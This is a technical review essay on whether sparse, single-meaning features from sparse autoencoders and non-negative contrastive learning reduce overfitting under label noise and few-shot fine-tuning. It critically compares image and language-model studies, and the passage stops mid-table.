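# Keeping features sparse and single-meaning during fine-tuning as a guard against overfitting

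## Overfitting in fine-tuning and features with a single meaning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained neural network for a particular task on a smaller dataset, often only a few thousand labelled examples. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large body of text or images, usually without human labels. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, while an image model may learn to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same photograph. The resulting internal descriptions are useful for many tasks, and fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) for one of them.

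A network with millions of weights can fit such a small training set almost exactly, including its coincidences. If most of the boathouses in the training photographs happen to stand under grey skies, a grey sky predicts the label "boathouse" nearly as well as a boathouse does. Such chance links cancel out in a large sample, where grey skies are spread over all classes. Overfitting is fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Its usual sign is high accuracy on the training examples with lower accuracy on validation examples, which researchers keep out of training. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image network on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the whole training set gave 90.5% training accuracy and 75.6% validation accuracy. With a tenth of the training set, training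 accuracy fell only slightly, to 88.5%, but validation accuracy fell to 49.2%.

Wrong labels make overfitting worse because no general property of the images supports them. Researchers usually simulate them with symmetric label noise, replacing each training label, with a fixed probability, by another class chosen uniformly at random. With 100 classes and a noise rate of 90%, 10% of the images in each class keep their correct label and about 0.9% receive each of the 99 wrong ones, so the correct label is still eleven times as common as any other. A classifier that can respond only to what the images of a class have in common may still recover the true class from such data. A classifier with enough capacity to fit each image separately will reproduce the training labels, 90% of which are wrong.

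A regularizer is any constraint on training that gives up some fit to the training data for better results on new data. The commonest form adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much task fit training gives up for a given reduction in the penalty. Weight decay, the most familiar case, penalizes large weights without considering what the network's internal quantities represent. Zhang and colleagues propose a constraint that takes meaning into account by keeping few internal features active at once during fine-tuning and limiting each to one meaning.

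### Features, concepts and superposition

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish features from concepts. A feature is one of the many numerical values by which a network represents an input. In the simplest case, it is one coordinate of a layer's output vector. More generally, it is a direction in the space of such vectors, and its activation value is how far the vector extends along that direction. A concept is a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, such as "mentions a protest" or "has fur". A feature is monosemantic if it is active for only one concept and polysemantic if it is active for several unrelated ones.

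Most coordinates in ordinary networks are polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a representation stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose that x₁ measures how much fur a picture shows and x₂ how much metal, each between 0 and 1, and that the network has only one coordinate, h, for both. If it sets h = x₁ − x₂, a cat gives a value near 0.8 and a car a value near −0.8, and later layers can tell them apart by the sign. But a cat asleep on a car gives a value near 0, as does an empty sky. Such collisions are rare if most pictures contain few concepts, so on average the shared coordinate loses less information than one that leaves a concept out. The monosemantic alternative is h = x₁, which records only fur. Zhang and colleagues use x₁ and x₁ − x₂ as their smallest theoretical model of monosemantic and polysemantic features.

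So with a fixed number of dimensions, a model can represent fewer concepts if each feature has a single meaning. Adding dimensions is one way to avoid this.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Peng and colleagues give the now common "top-K" version in full. For a representation x of D numbers and a dictionary of M entries, the encoder and the decoder are

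z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first centres the representation x by subtracting a learned vector, b_pre. Each of the M rows of W_enc corresponds to one dictionary entry and turns the centred vector into a score for that entry. Adding b_enc shifts each score by a learned amount, which makes the entry easier or harder to activate. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The result, z, is the list of feature activations, at most K of which are non-zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction in the original space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's activation by its column, sums the results and adds a learned offset, b_dec, to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖x̂ − x‖².

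For example, with six entries and K = 2, scores of 0.1, 2.3, −0.4, 0.9, 0.2 and −1.1 become 0, 2.3, 0, 0.9, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is 2.3 times the second column plus 0.9 times the fourth, plus the offset.

This loss has no term for meaning. We can still expect meaningful entries because a collection of texts or images covers many concepts while each text or image contains few, so a good description in few terms will tend to use concepts as its terms. For that reason M is usually much larger than D. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler design in their image experiments. Their encoder, as printed, has no b_enc, the decoder adds b_pre back, and the layers have 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs with 256 features active. This dictionary is no wider than the representation it rewrites, so any effect it has on giving features a single meaning comes from the limit on active features, not from extra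 width.

Their other source of monosemantic features works during pretraining. Contrastive learning trains an image network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of a photograph and dissimilar vectors to different photographs. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with *Beyond Interpretability*, points out that this kind of loss depends only on the similarities between vectors. Rotating the whole space leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in training favors lining up a single coordinate with a single concept. The paper therefore passes the output through ReLU, so that no coordinate can be negative. Most rotations of a non-negative, sparse set of vectors would produce negative values, so the vectors can no longer be rotated freely. Around 90% of the coordinates were zero for a given image, compared with almost none in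 the ordinary contrastive network.

### Three things called sparse

Activation sparsity is the share of features that are zero for a given input. An SAE with 4,096 entries and K = 32 has at most 32 nonzero entries on any input, so its activation sparsity is always at least 99.2%.

Fine-tuning can also be sparse in the features that it changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tune CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions. For each training image, they compute the SAE features of the pretrained model, s⁰, and of the model being fine-tuned, sᶠᵗ. One of the penalties they propose is proportional to ‖sᶠᵗ − s⁰‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes, and it pushes most of those changes to zero. The sparsity of the changes is independent of the sparsity of the activations. If fine-tuning replaces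 all 32 active features with 32 others, the activations are as sparse as before, but 64 features have changed. Conversely, fine-tuning can change just one coordinate of a dense representation.

Fine-tuning can also be sparse in its weight changes, leaving most weights at their pretrained values. This alone does not limit changes to the features, because altering one weight in an early layer can shift every feature in later layers. Not every restriction on weights makes the changes sparse. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them, which may well alter every entry of a weight matrix. Morelli and colleagues object that constraints on parameter updates generally do not distinguish meaningful features from incidental ones.

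### Sparse features with several meanings

Zhang and colleagues apply their methods to activations, and for language models they also use the share of zeros as a proxy for monosemanticity. But a sparse feature can have more than one meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026; a different Zhang and Wang) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. The feature would be very sparse, active on about 0.01% of the words and word-pieces in a large body of text, but it would have two unrelated meanings.

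In real models, a feature can be dense and still have a single meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied SAE features of Google's Gemma 2 2B language model that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some of them track a single quantity, the distance of the current token from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Every token has such a position, so a feature that tracks it can hardly be sparse. Sun and colleagues also removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. Far fewer dense features appeared, which is some evidence that these features reflect the model and not a fault of SAE training. Dense features don't always have a single meaning, though. Others in the same model seemed to attach to whatever the text was about, such as a casino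 in one passage and health care in another.

Forcing an SAE to be sparser can even make its features mix concepts. *Sparse but Wrong (2025)* reports experiments on artificial data with five known concepts, two of which are present in an average input. When the SAE could use only 1.8 features per input on average, its features for four of the concepts also included a component of the fifth. The mixing increased with the correlation between the concepts and disappeared when the correlation was zero. *Feature Hedging (2025)* reports that too small a dictionary has a similar effect, because the squared error is lower when one feature reconstructs two related concepts imperfectly than when it reconstructs one of them well.

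Sparsity and single meaning often occur together in features. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models (2025)* attributes the gain in monosemanticity from SAEs mainly to sparsity and wider dictionaries. But counting zeros gives at best indirect evidence of whether features have a single meaning.

### Semantic consistency and what it measures

For image models Zhang and colleagues use a more direct measure, semantic consistency, which they take from Wang and colleagues. For one feature, it is the share of the inputs activating it that belong to their most frequent class. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning (2026)* writes it out. If S_j is the set of inputs on which feature j has an absolute value above 0.00001, then

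SC_j = (number of inputs in S_j from the most frequent class) / (number of inputs in S_j)

If a feature is active on 60 validation images, of which 45 show boathouses, 9 show piers and 6 show barns, its semantic consistency is 45/60, or 75%.

With 100 classes of 50 images each, a feature that is active on every image scores 1% whatever it represents, because the most frequent class supplies only 50 of the 5,000 images. Even a feature with a large value for every dog and a tiny one for everything else would score 1%, since any value above the threshold counts in full. Zhang and colleagues report exactly 1.0% for the ordinary contrastive model on both ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that also has 100 classes. Nearly all features of such models are non-zero on every image, so they get the lowest possible score. The score shows that the features are dense, but not how mixed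 their meanings are.

The non-negative model scored 12.3% on ImageNet-100 and 8.2% on CIFAR-100, and the SAE scored 7.2% and 3.1%. Sparsity may explain part of these scores. A meaningless feature that is active on a random 500 of 5,000 images would score a little above 2%, because about 11 of those 500 images would fall in its largest class by chance. Most of the reported scores are well above that level, though the SAE's 3.1% is not far above it. The comparison also assumes that all features are active about equally often. Rarer features score higher even when they are meaningless. One that is active on ten random images scores at least 10%, and one that is active on a single image scores 100%. If some features are active much less often than others, the average score may therefore rise without any gain in meaning. The same caution applies after fine-tuning, where the reported gap between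 ordinary and non-negative models is even wider.

Another weakness is that the measure equates concepts with class labels. A feature for stripes that is equally active on zebras, tigers and barber's poles has one meaning but scores 33%. The measure also counts only the largest class, so a feature with its images split evenly between two classes scores 50%, the same as one with half its images in one class and the rest spread evenly over fifty others. For this reason, *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* adds semantic entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes, where p is the share of each class. For equally strong activations, the entropy is 0.69 in the two-class case and 2.65 in the other. One version computes the shares from the average activation strength in each class, so a feature with large values for dogs and tiny ones elsewhere would no longer look like noise.

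### Newer measures

There is still no agreed way to define or measure monosemanticity, as Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, observe. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, takes in something that semantic consistency leaves out, namely whether other features carry the same concept. They collect texts with and without a given concept and train a decision tree to tell them apart from the SAE's features. The accuracy of the single best feature is its capacity, a₀. They then remove that feature and record the best accuracy that any other feature achieves, a₁. The local score is 2 × (a₀ − a₁), which is 1 if the concept was nowhere else to be found. A global score starts from 1 and subtracts the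 average gain in accuracy from letting the tree use further features. The final score is

FMS = a₀ × (local score + global score) / 2

averaged over concepts. For a published SAE of the Llama 3 language model, Härle and colleagues give an example with a capacity of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. These rounded figures yield 0.33, and the paper reports 0.34, against an ideal of 1. The low local score means that removing the best feature cost only five points of accuracy: the concept was spread over several features.

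Because the tree splits on a cut-off value and not on whether a feature is zero, a dense feature can score well if its values separate the two groups of texts. This removes the worst fault of semantic consistency, but the score can still miss a feature's second meaning. If no text in the comparison group mentions Los Angeles, the Socrates feature will score as a perfect detector of Socrates. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues) also compares the whole distribution of a feature's values across concepts, not just whether the feature is active.

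Other measures do not use concept labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores a feature by using a separate image model to measure the similarity of the images that activate it, and a large human study supported the score. Filus and Pokuciński found that the score depends heavily on which separate model is used. The average similarity between any two images is 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in the image model DINOv3, and scores computed with CLIP are consistently higher. Their alternative needs no separate model because it compares the sets of SAE features active on each pair of images.

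Zhang and Wang had a language model describe each feature in words, then rank three unseen examples by activation strength using only the description. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked all three correctly in 61.8% of trials for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation, and in 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it means that an unweighted average over features overstates the interpretability of those that matter most to the representation.

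### The supposed cost in accuracy

*Beyond Interpretability* challenges what Zhang and colleagues call a prevailing belief, that interpretable features make a model less accurate. They trace this belief to three works. Gao and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs made a language model's features more monosemantic but worsened its predictions on downstream tasks. Elhage and colleagues (2022) found poorer reconstruction from monosemantic representations in a toy model, and Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found a negative correlation between monosemanticity and expressive power. The belief has a sound basis, because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain information that the original representation lacked, and it generally contains less. Likewise, the coordinate h = x₁ does not help anyone who needs to know about metal.

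Zhang and colleagues dispute this. They claim that monosemantic features are more robust than polysemantic ones, and that models built on them do better with noisy inputs, wrong labels, few examples and data unlike the training data. Their results with clean labels are still largely consistent with the older belief. A linear classifier on frozen features reached 66.8% on ImageNet-100 with ordinary features, 66.8% with non-negative ones and 66.1% with SAE features. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 54.6%, 52.8% and 54.5%. Monosemantic features thus lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.8 points when the labels were right. The dispute is mainly over what happens when labels are scarce or wrong. A loss of expressive power might help there, as any regularizer can, by making the model less able to fit errors.

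It is doubtful that this holds outside image models. In a study summarized by Peng and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared classifiers trained on the representations of Google's Gemma 2 9B with classifiers trained on the features of an SAE for the same model. When they repeated the comparison with scarce data and with label noise, conditions in which monosemantic features should help, the SAE features did not beat the raw representations in either case.

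## Training a classifier on frozen sparse features with wrong labels

Linear probing means training only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, so only the classifier can overfit. In the text study just described, SAE features brought no benefit in this setting, but Zhang and colleagues report a benefit for images.

For each class c, the classifier has a vector w_c with one weight per feature, and it predicts the class with the largest score w_c · f(x), where f(x) is the vector of features. With 2,048 features and 100 classes, it has about 205,000 weights. A linear classifier on 2,048 features can reproduce almost any labelling of about 2,000 images, but CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the classifier cannot memorize most of the wrong labels. It can still overfit, though less severely. If the images wrongly labelled "pier" happen to contain more snow than average, training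 will give snow a positive weight for piers, and the classifier will make mistakes on new snowy pictures.

### How non-negative contrastive learning produces sparse features

The ordinary features come from SimCLR, a widely used form of contrastive learning. For each photograph, training compares two altered copies, x and x⁺, with M copies of other photographs, x₁⁻ to x_M⁻. The non-negative version of Wang and colleagues replaces the output f(x) by f₊(x) = ReLU(f(x)) and minimizes

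L = −E log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + (1/M) Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻)) ]

where s⁺ = f₊(x) · f₊(x⁺) is the similarity of the two copies and sᵢ⁻ = f₊(x) · f₊(xᵢ⁻) is the similarity to the i-th other photograph. E stands for the average over the training data. The loss falls as s⁺ rises and as each sᵢ⁻ falls. Without the ReLU, it is the ordinary contrastive loss.

The ReLU makes the features sparse because it removes negative values, so the terms of a dot product cannot cancel out. The vectors (2, 1) and (−1, 2) have a dot product of −2 + 2 = 0, although both features are non-zero in both vectors. If no value can be negative, the dot product is zero only when no feature is active in both vectors. Lowering the similarity between unrelated photographs therefore tends to give them separate sets of active features.

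Wang and colleagues also use a closely related loss to derive what ideal training would produce. They assume that the two copies behave like independent draws from one hidden class, such as a breed of dog, and that the network has one coordinate per hidden class. One best solution makes each coordinate proportional to the probability that the image belongs to one hidden class. If each hidden class has at least one image that belongs to it alone, this solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the coordinates. A linear classifier on such features could be as accurate as any classifier. Trained networks are far from this ideal. Semantic consistency was 12.3% on ImageNet-100, and in one case 86 of 512 features were not active on any image.

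A more familiar way to get sparse features is to add λ times the sum of their absolute values to the loss. Wang and colleagues tried this with λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Only 0.03% of the features counted as zero, against 69.65% with the ReLU. A linear probe on these features reached 84.1% accuracy, against 86.2% with the ReLU and 85.4% for the ordinary model. This is a weak test of the penalty, because gradient training seldom brings a value to exactly zero and the count includes only values below 0.00001. It would miss features that the penalty made tiny but left above that threshold.

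### Accuracy from clean labels to 90% noise

Zhang and colleagues get the other set of sparse features by training their SAE on the outputs of the ordinary contrastive model. At most 256 of its 2,048 latents (dictionary entries) are active for any image, so at least 87.5% are zero. The classifier takes these activations as input, not the SAE's reconstruction of the original features.

All three sets of features come from ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. Zhang and colleagues pretrained it without labels on either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They then froze it and trained a linear classifier for 50 epochs on labels with symmetric noise. The wrong labels could affect only the classifier, and the validation labels were correct. The table gives validation accuracy in percent at five noise rates.

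| Data and features | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 66.8 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet-100, SAE | 66.1 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet-100, non-negative | 66.8 | 65.5 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 54.6 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100, SAE | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100, non-negative | 52.8 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 45.0 |

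With 90% label noise on ImageNet-100, the SAE features beat the ordinary ones by 11.2 points and the non-negative features beat them by 13.6. On CIFAR-100 the gains are 2.6 and 9.6 points. The reported spreads are between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the larger gaps.

The gains are much smaller at moderate noise rates. An earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues has results for every rate from 0 to 90% in steps of ten, though its values differ slightly from the later version's. On ImageNet-100, the SAE's advantage was 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 points at 20%, 30% and 40% noise, but 5.4 points at 80% and 11.5 at 90%. The non-negative features did better in the middle of the range, gaining 3.8 points at 30%, but their advantage also grew fastest at the end, from 8.7 points at 80% to 13.7 at 90%.

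### What 90% noise leaves in the labels

Accuracy can reach 48% with nine labels in ten wrong because the true label is still eleven times as common as any other. Symmetric noise makes the true label harder to detect, but with K classes it remains the most common one as long as the noise rate η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 99% for 100 classes.

How much harder can be worked out for a simple classifier that compares the average features of the images under each label. The images labelled "boathouse" are now a mixture of some real boathouses and a few images from each of the other 99 classes. The images labelled "pier" are a similar mixture, so most of the contamination cancels when we subtract one average from the other. What remains is the true difference between boathouses and piers, multiplied by

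1 − ηK/(K − 1)

For 100 classes and 90% noise, this factor is exactly 1/11, so the difference points in the same direction but is one eleventh as large. The random variation in the averages is no smaller. That variation falls with the square root of the number of images, so we would need about 11² = 121 times as many images to see the difference as clearly as with correct labels.

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. By this estimate, they are about as useful as 243 correctly labelled images at 30% noise, 78 at 60%, 18 at 80% and 4 at 90%. A trained probe need not follow these numbers closely, but they help explain why accuracy falls faster at high noise. On ImageNet-100, the ordinary features lose 11.9 points between 0 and 60% noise and 20.4 points between 60% and 90%. Extreme label noise is therefore, in effect, a severe shortage of data, and regularizers usually help most when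 data is scarce.

### Noisy images and unfamiliar styles

Zhang and colleagues also trained the classifiers on clean ImageNet-100 images with correct labels and tested them on altered validation images. With the strongest Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.6), accuracy was 28.9% for the ordinary features, 30.7% for the SAE and 33.3% for the non-negative features. Uniform noise reduced accuracy less, and the differences were smaller. At its strongest setting, the results were 60.7%, 61.1% and 61.9%, in the same order. They then tested on sketches of the same kinds of objects, images with altered artistic styles and images with common corruptions. On these three sets, the SAE outperformed the ordinary features by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and the non-negative features outperformed them by 1.7 to 2.2 points.

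These gains are consistent but modest, and they may depend on which layer's output the classifier is trained on. In SimCLR, a small network called the projector follows the ResNet during pretraining. Researchers usually discard it afterwards because the ResNet's own output works better for classification. Non-negative contrastive learning applies its ReLU to the projector's output. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on both outputs. For the ordinary model on ImageNet-100, accuracy was 66.8% with the projector's 2,048 outputs and 68.7% with the ResNet's output. Zhang and colleagues describe a classifier placed after the frozen backbone, which usually means the ResNet alone. But they probably used the projector's output, because their SAE's 2,048 inputs and their figure of 66.8% both match it.

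If so, discarding the projector would have helped more under distribution shift than making its output sparse. At the ResNet's output, Wang and colleagues' ordinary model scored 27.1% on sketches, 19.6% on altered styles and 34.5% on corruptions, compared with 25.2%, 18.7% and 33.6% for Zhang and colleagues' non-negative features. This comparison is loose because the figures come from two papers whose training may have differed. But it suggests that the same network had better ordinary features than the ones used in the label-noise experiment.

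Non-negative pretraining also improved the results at the ResNet's output, by 0.9 points on sketches and by 1.6 on each of the other two sets. The method's ReLU does not act on that output, so some of the benefit may come from a better network overall and not from the sparsity of the classifier's input features.

### Missing controls

In the label-noise experiment, the non-negative and ordinary features come from different networks, which the code published by Zhang and colleagues pretrains in separate runs, one with the ReLU and one without. The SAE comparison avoids this problem because its features come from the ordinary network. Its gain of 11.2 points on ImageNet-100 is the best evidence here that changing the form of the features can help. On CIFAR-100, however, the SAE features gained only 2.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the non-negative network.

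A more serious omission is a tuned penalty on the classifier. The usual defence against noisy labels in a linear model is to penalize large weights or stop training early, with the strength chosen on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues state how long they trained the probe but report no search over penalties. One of their results suggests that tuning matters. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the non-negative features rose from 52.8% to 54.2% when 10% of the labels were made wrong. Wrong labels contain no useful information about the images, so they can help only by changing how the classifier trains, much as a regularizer would. A suitable penalty might have given the same improvement with clean labels, and a larger improvement for the ordinary features at 90% noise.

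Feature scale could also affect the comparison. With a fixed learning rate and number of epochs, doubling every feature makes the classifier's scores change about four times as fast at first. A classifier trained on smaller features therefore fits the training labels less closely in the same time, as if training had stopped early. The SAE and the ordinary model may produce features at different scales, and only separate tuning for each would rule out this effect.

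The experiment also does not separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of single meaning. To help separate them, Zhang and colleagues could have applied a plain ReLU to the ordinary features, or kept the 256 largest and set the rest to zero. Neither operation learns new directions, so neither should do much to separate concepts. If accuracy at 90% noise still rose, we would have to credit sparsity or the loss of information that comes with it. If it did not, the case that single-meaning features help would be much stronger.

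Semantic consistency, their measure of monosemanticity, helps only a little with this question. The gain at 90% noise is smallest for the SAE on CIFAR-100, which has the lowest consistency (3.1%), and largest for the non-negative features on ImageNet-100, which have the highest (12.3%). The two cases in between break the pattern, with a gain of 11.2 points at 7.2% consistency and 9.6 points at 8.2%. Four cases from two datasets cannot establish much, especially because the measure itself rises with sparsity.

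Another possibility is that the sparse models leave the classifier fewer useful features for fitting wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 512 most active of the 2,048 non-negative features, accuracy with clean labels stayed at 68.9%. With 512 features chosen at random, it fell to 64.3%. So the most active quarter of the features held nearly everything the classifier needed. A simple test of whether fewer dimensions give the same protection would be to reduce the ordinary features to a few hundred principal components, the directions along which they vary most.

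### Probes on a language model

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses several of these controls in its study of text. The researchers expected SAE features to help when data are scarce or labels are wrong, for much the same reason as Zhang and colleagues. They took Gemma's internal vector from layer 20 at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between the "yes" and "no" training examples. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the top 16 or 128 features, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights.

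The baselines were stronger than in the image experiments. The researchers trained a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, a logistic regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees and small neural networks on the raw vectors, trying ten settings of each. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

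Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would help a practitioner. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with SAE probes included, and compared the test scores. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They repeated the comparison at 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 and found no meaningful improvement at any of them. At the smallest sizes they often selected SAE probes, but mainly because many methods had perfect validation scores and they broke ties in favor of SAE probes.

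To test label noise, they flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels. Wrong validation labels would have made the selection unreliable, so they compared a single 128-feature SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw vectors. The SAE probe was better on many individual tasks but showed no average advantage at any noise rate. The results on scarce data and label noise also held for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B.

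With two classes, label noise at rate η multiplies the difference between classes by 1 − 2η, so a rate of 50% leaves no information in the labels. The factor is 1/11 at a rate of about 45%, so the text study covers noise as severe as the image study's worst case of 90%. The text study also leaves more room for overfitting. Gemma's vectors have 3,584 numbers, more than there are training examples, so a linear classifier without a penalty could usually fit every wrong label. A tuned penalty on the raw vectors apparently matched any protection the SAE features offered.

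The designs differ in other ways that could favor sparse features in the image study. Zhang and colleagues trained their SAE for the image collection they tested it on, while Kantamneni and colleagues used published SAEs trained on general text, and these may lack a feature for the concept being probed. Kantamneni and colleagues also used the noisy labels to select features for their probes. With thousands of features to choose from and nearly half the labels wrong, some features will make the top 128 by chance. The image classifier uses all 2,048 latents, so it has no selection step. The text study also has no counterpart to non-negative pretraining, which gave the larger gains on images.

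Stronger baselines also lowered the SAE probes' win rate in the text study. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each feature's largest activation anywhere in the text. These probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When the researchers let the baselines use the whole text in a comparable way, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Among the published SAEs for Gemma, the less sparse ones, which have more active features per input, made better probes on average. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who found that SAE probes using the whole text won on safety-related tasks, but the baselines in that study used only one token.

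SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, although sparse image features had gained a point or two in that condition. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, and it was not active on the French phrase. The feature's clear, single meaning was narrower than the task required.

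The text result closest to the claim about images involves real labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority disagreed with 25% of the labels (an earlier check by native speakers had found 13%). The researchers trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the votes. On the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned, the SAE classifiers reproduced fewer of the apparent errors. A single SAE feature did best, a 128-feature SAE probe came second, and logistic regression on the raw vectors was well behind. But all three were about equally accurate on the whole test set, so the SAE classifiers must have made more mistakes on the sentences whose labels the vote had upheld.

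## Few-shot and noisy-label fine-tuning with non-negative features

Fine-tuning a whole network can overfit far more than training a classifier on frozen features, because it changes the features as well as the classifier. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, enough to memorize the wrong labels of many individual images. Zhang and colleagues try to reduce this overfitting with a small change to the loss, called non-negative cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues had introduced earlier.

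### The two losses

Ordinary classification training minimizes the cross-entropy

L_CE = −E log [ exp(f(x) · w_y) / Σ_c exp(f(x) · w_c) ]

where y is the label of image x, f(x) and w_c are the feature vector and class weights introduced earlier, and the sum runs over all classes. The fraction is the probability that the classifier assigns to the labelled class, so the loss is low when that probability is close to 1. The non-negative version is

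L_NCE = −E log [ exp(f₊(x) · w_y) / Σ_c exp(f₊(x) · w_c) ], with f₊(x) = ReLU(f(x))

The classifier now receives the features only after the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Everything else stays the same, and both the network and the classifier continue to train. Unlike a penalty weighted by λ, this constraint has no strength to tune.

The original definition by Wang and colleagues is stricter because it also applies the ReLU to the class weights, so a feature can count in favor of a class but never against it. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues print, class weights can be negative, so fur can count against "boathouse".

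### One training step

Suppose there are only two classes, boathouse and pier, and four features. For a photograph labelled "boathouse", the network produces f(x) = (2, −1, 1, −3). The class weights are (0.5, −1, 0, 0.5) for boathouse and (0, 1, 0.5, −0.5) for pier.

With the ordinary loss, all four values reach the classifier. The scores are 0.5 for boathouse and 1.0 for pier, so boathouse, the labelled class, gets a probability of 38%. With the non-negative loss, the classifier receives (2, 0, 1, 0). The scores become 1.0 for boathouse and 0.5 for pier, which raises the probability of boathouse to 62%.

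Training then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each value to lower the loss. For feature j, the push is the probability of the wrong class times the difference between the feature's boathouse and pier weights. The ReLU passes this push on where its input was positive and blocks it where the input was negative.

| Feature | Value | Push, ordinary loss | Value after ReLU | Push, non-negative loss |
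|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.31 | 2 | +0.19 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.31 | 1 | −0.19 |
| 4 | −3 | +0.62 | 0 | 0 |

Features 2 and 4 receive no gradient from this photograph. Their class weights receive none either, because the gradient for a class weight is proportional to the value of the feature it multiplies, which is zero here.

The third feature counts toward "pier", so the step lowers it. If later steps lower it past zero, it will be inactive for this photograph. Raising the fourth feature well above zero would help the classifier recognize the boathouse, but the ReLU's gradient is zero at −3, so the feature tends to stay inactive. Training on an image can therefore switch a feature off directly, but can switch it back on only as a side effect of changing earlier layers that all features share. This asymmetry makes features sparse even though the loss does not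 reward zeros. It does not guarantee any particular level of sparsity, and a network could in principle reach a low loss with features that are positive on every image.

A feature that falls below zero on every image gets no gradient, so it stays inactive unless such a side effect revives it. To try to fix this in non-negative pretraining, Wang and colleagues kept the ReLU's output but computed the gradient as if the function were GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU that has some slope for negative inputs. This made the features more diverse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worked less well than the plain ReLU on ImageNet-100. Zhang and colleagues chose the plain ReLU for their fine-tuning on ImageNet-100.

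The constraint also discards whatever the negative values represented. *AbsTopK* (2025) objects to sparse autoencoders that allow only non-negative activations, arguing that many directions carry meaning in both their positive and negative values. Its example is a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A non-negative representation needs two coordinates for the same contrast. The −3 in the worked example misled the classifier, but for another image it might have been the best evidence available.

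### Fine-tuning on part of the training set

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 as before, then fine-tuned it for 100 epochs with each loss on random samples of 10, 20 and 50% of the labelled training set and on the full set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of training set | Training, ordinary | Training, non-negative | Validation, ordinary | Validation, non-negative |
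|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| 20% | 89.7 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
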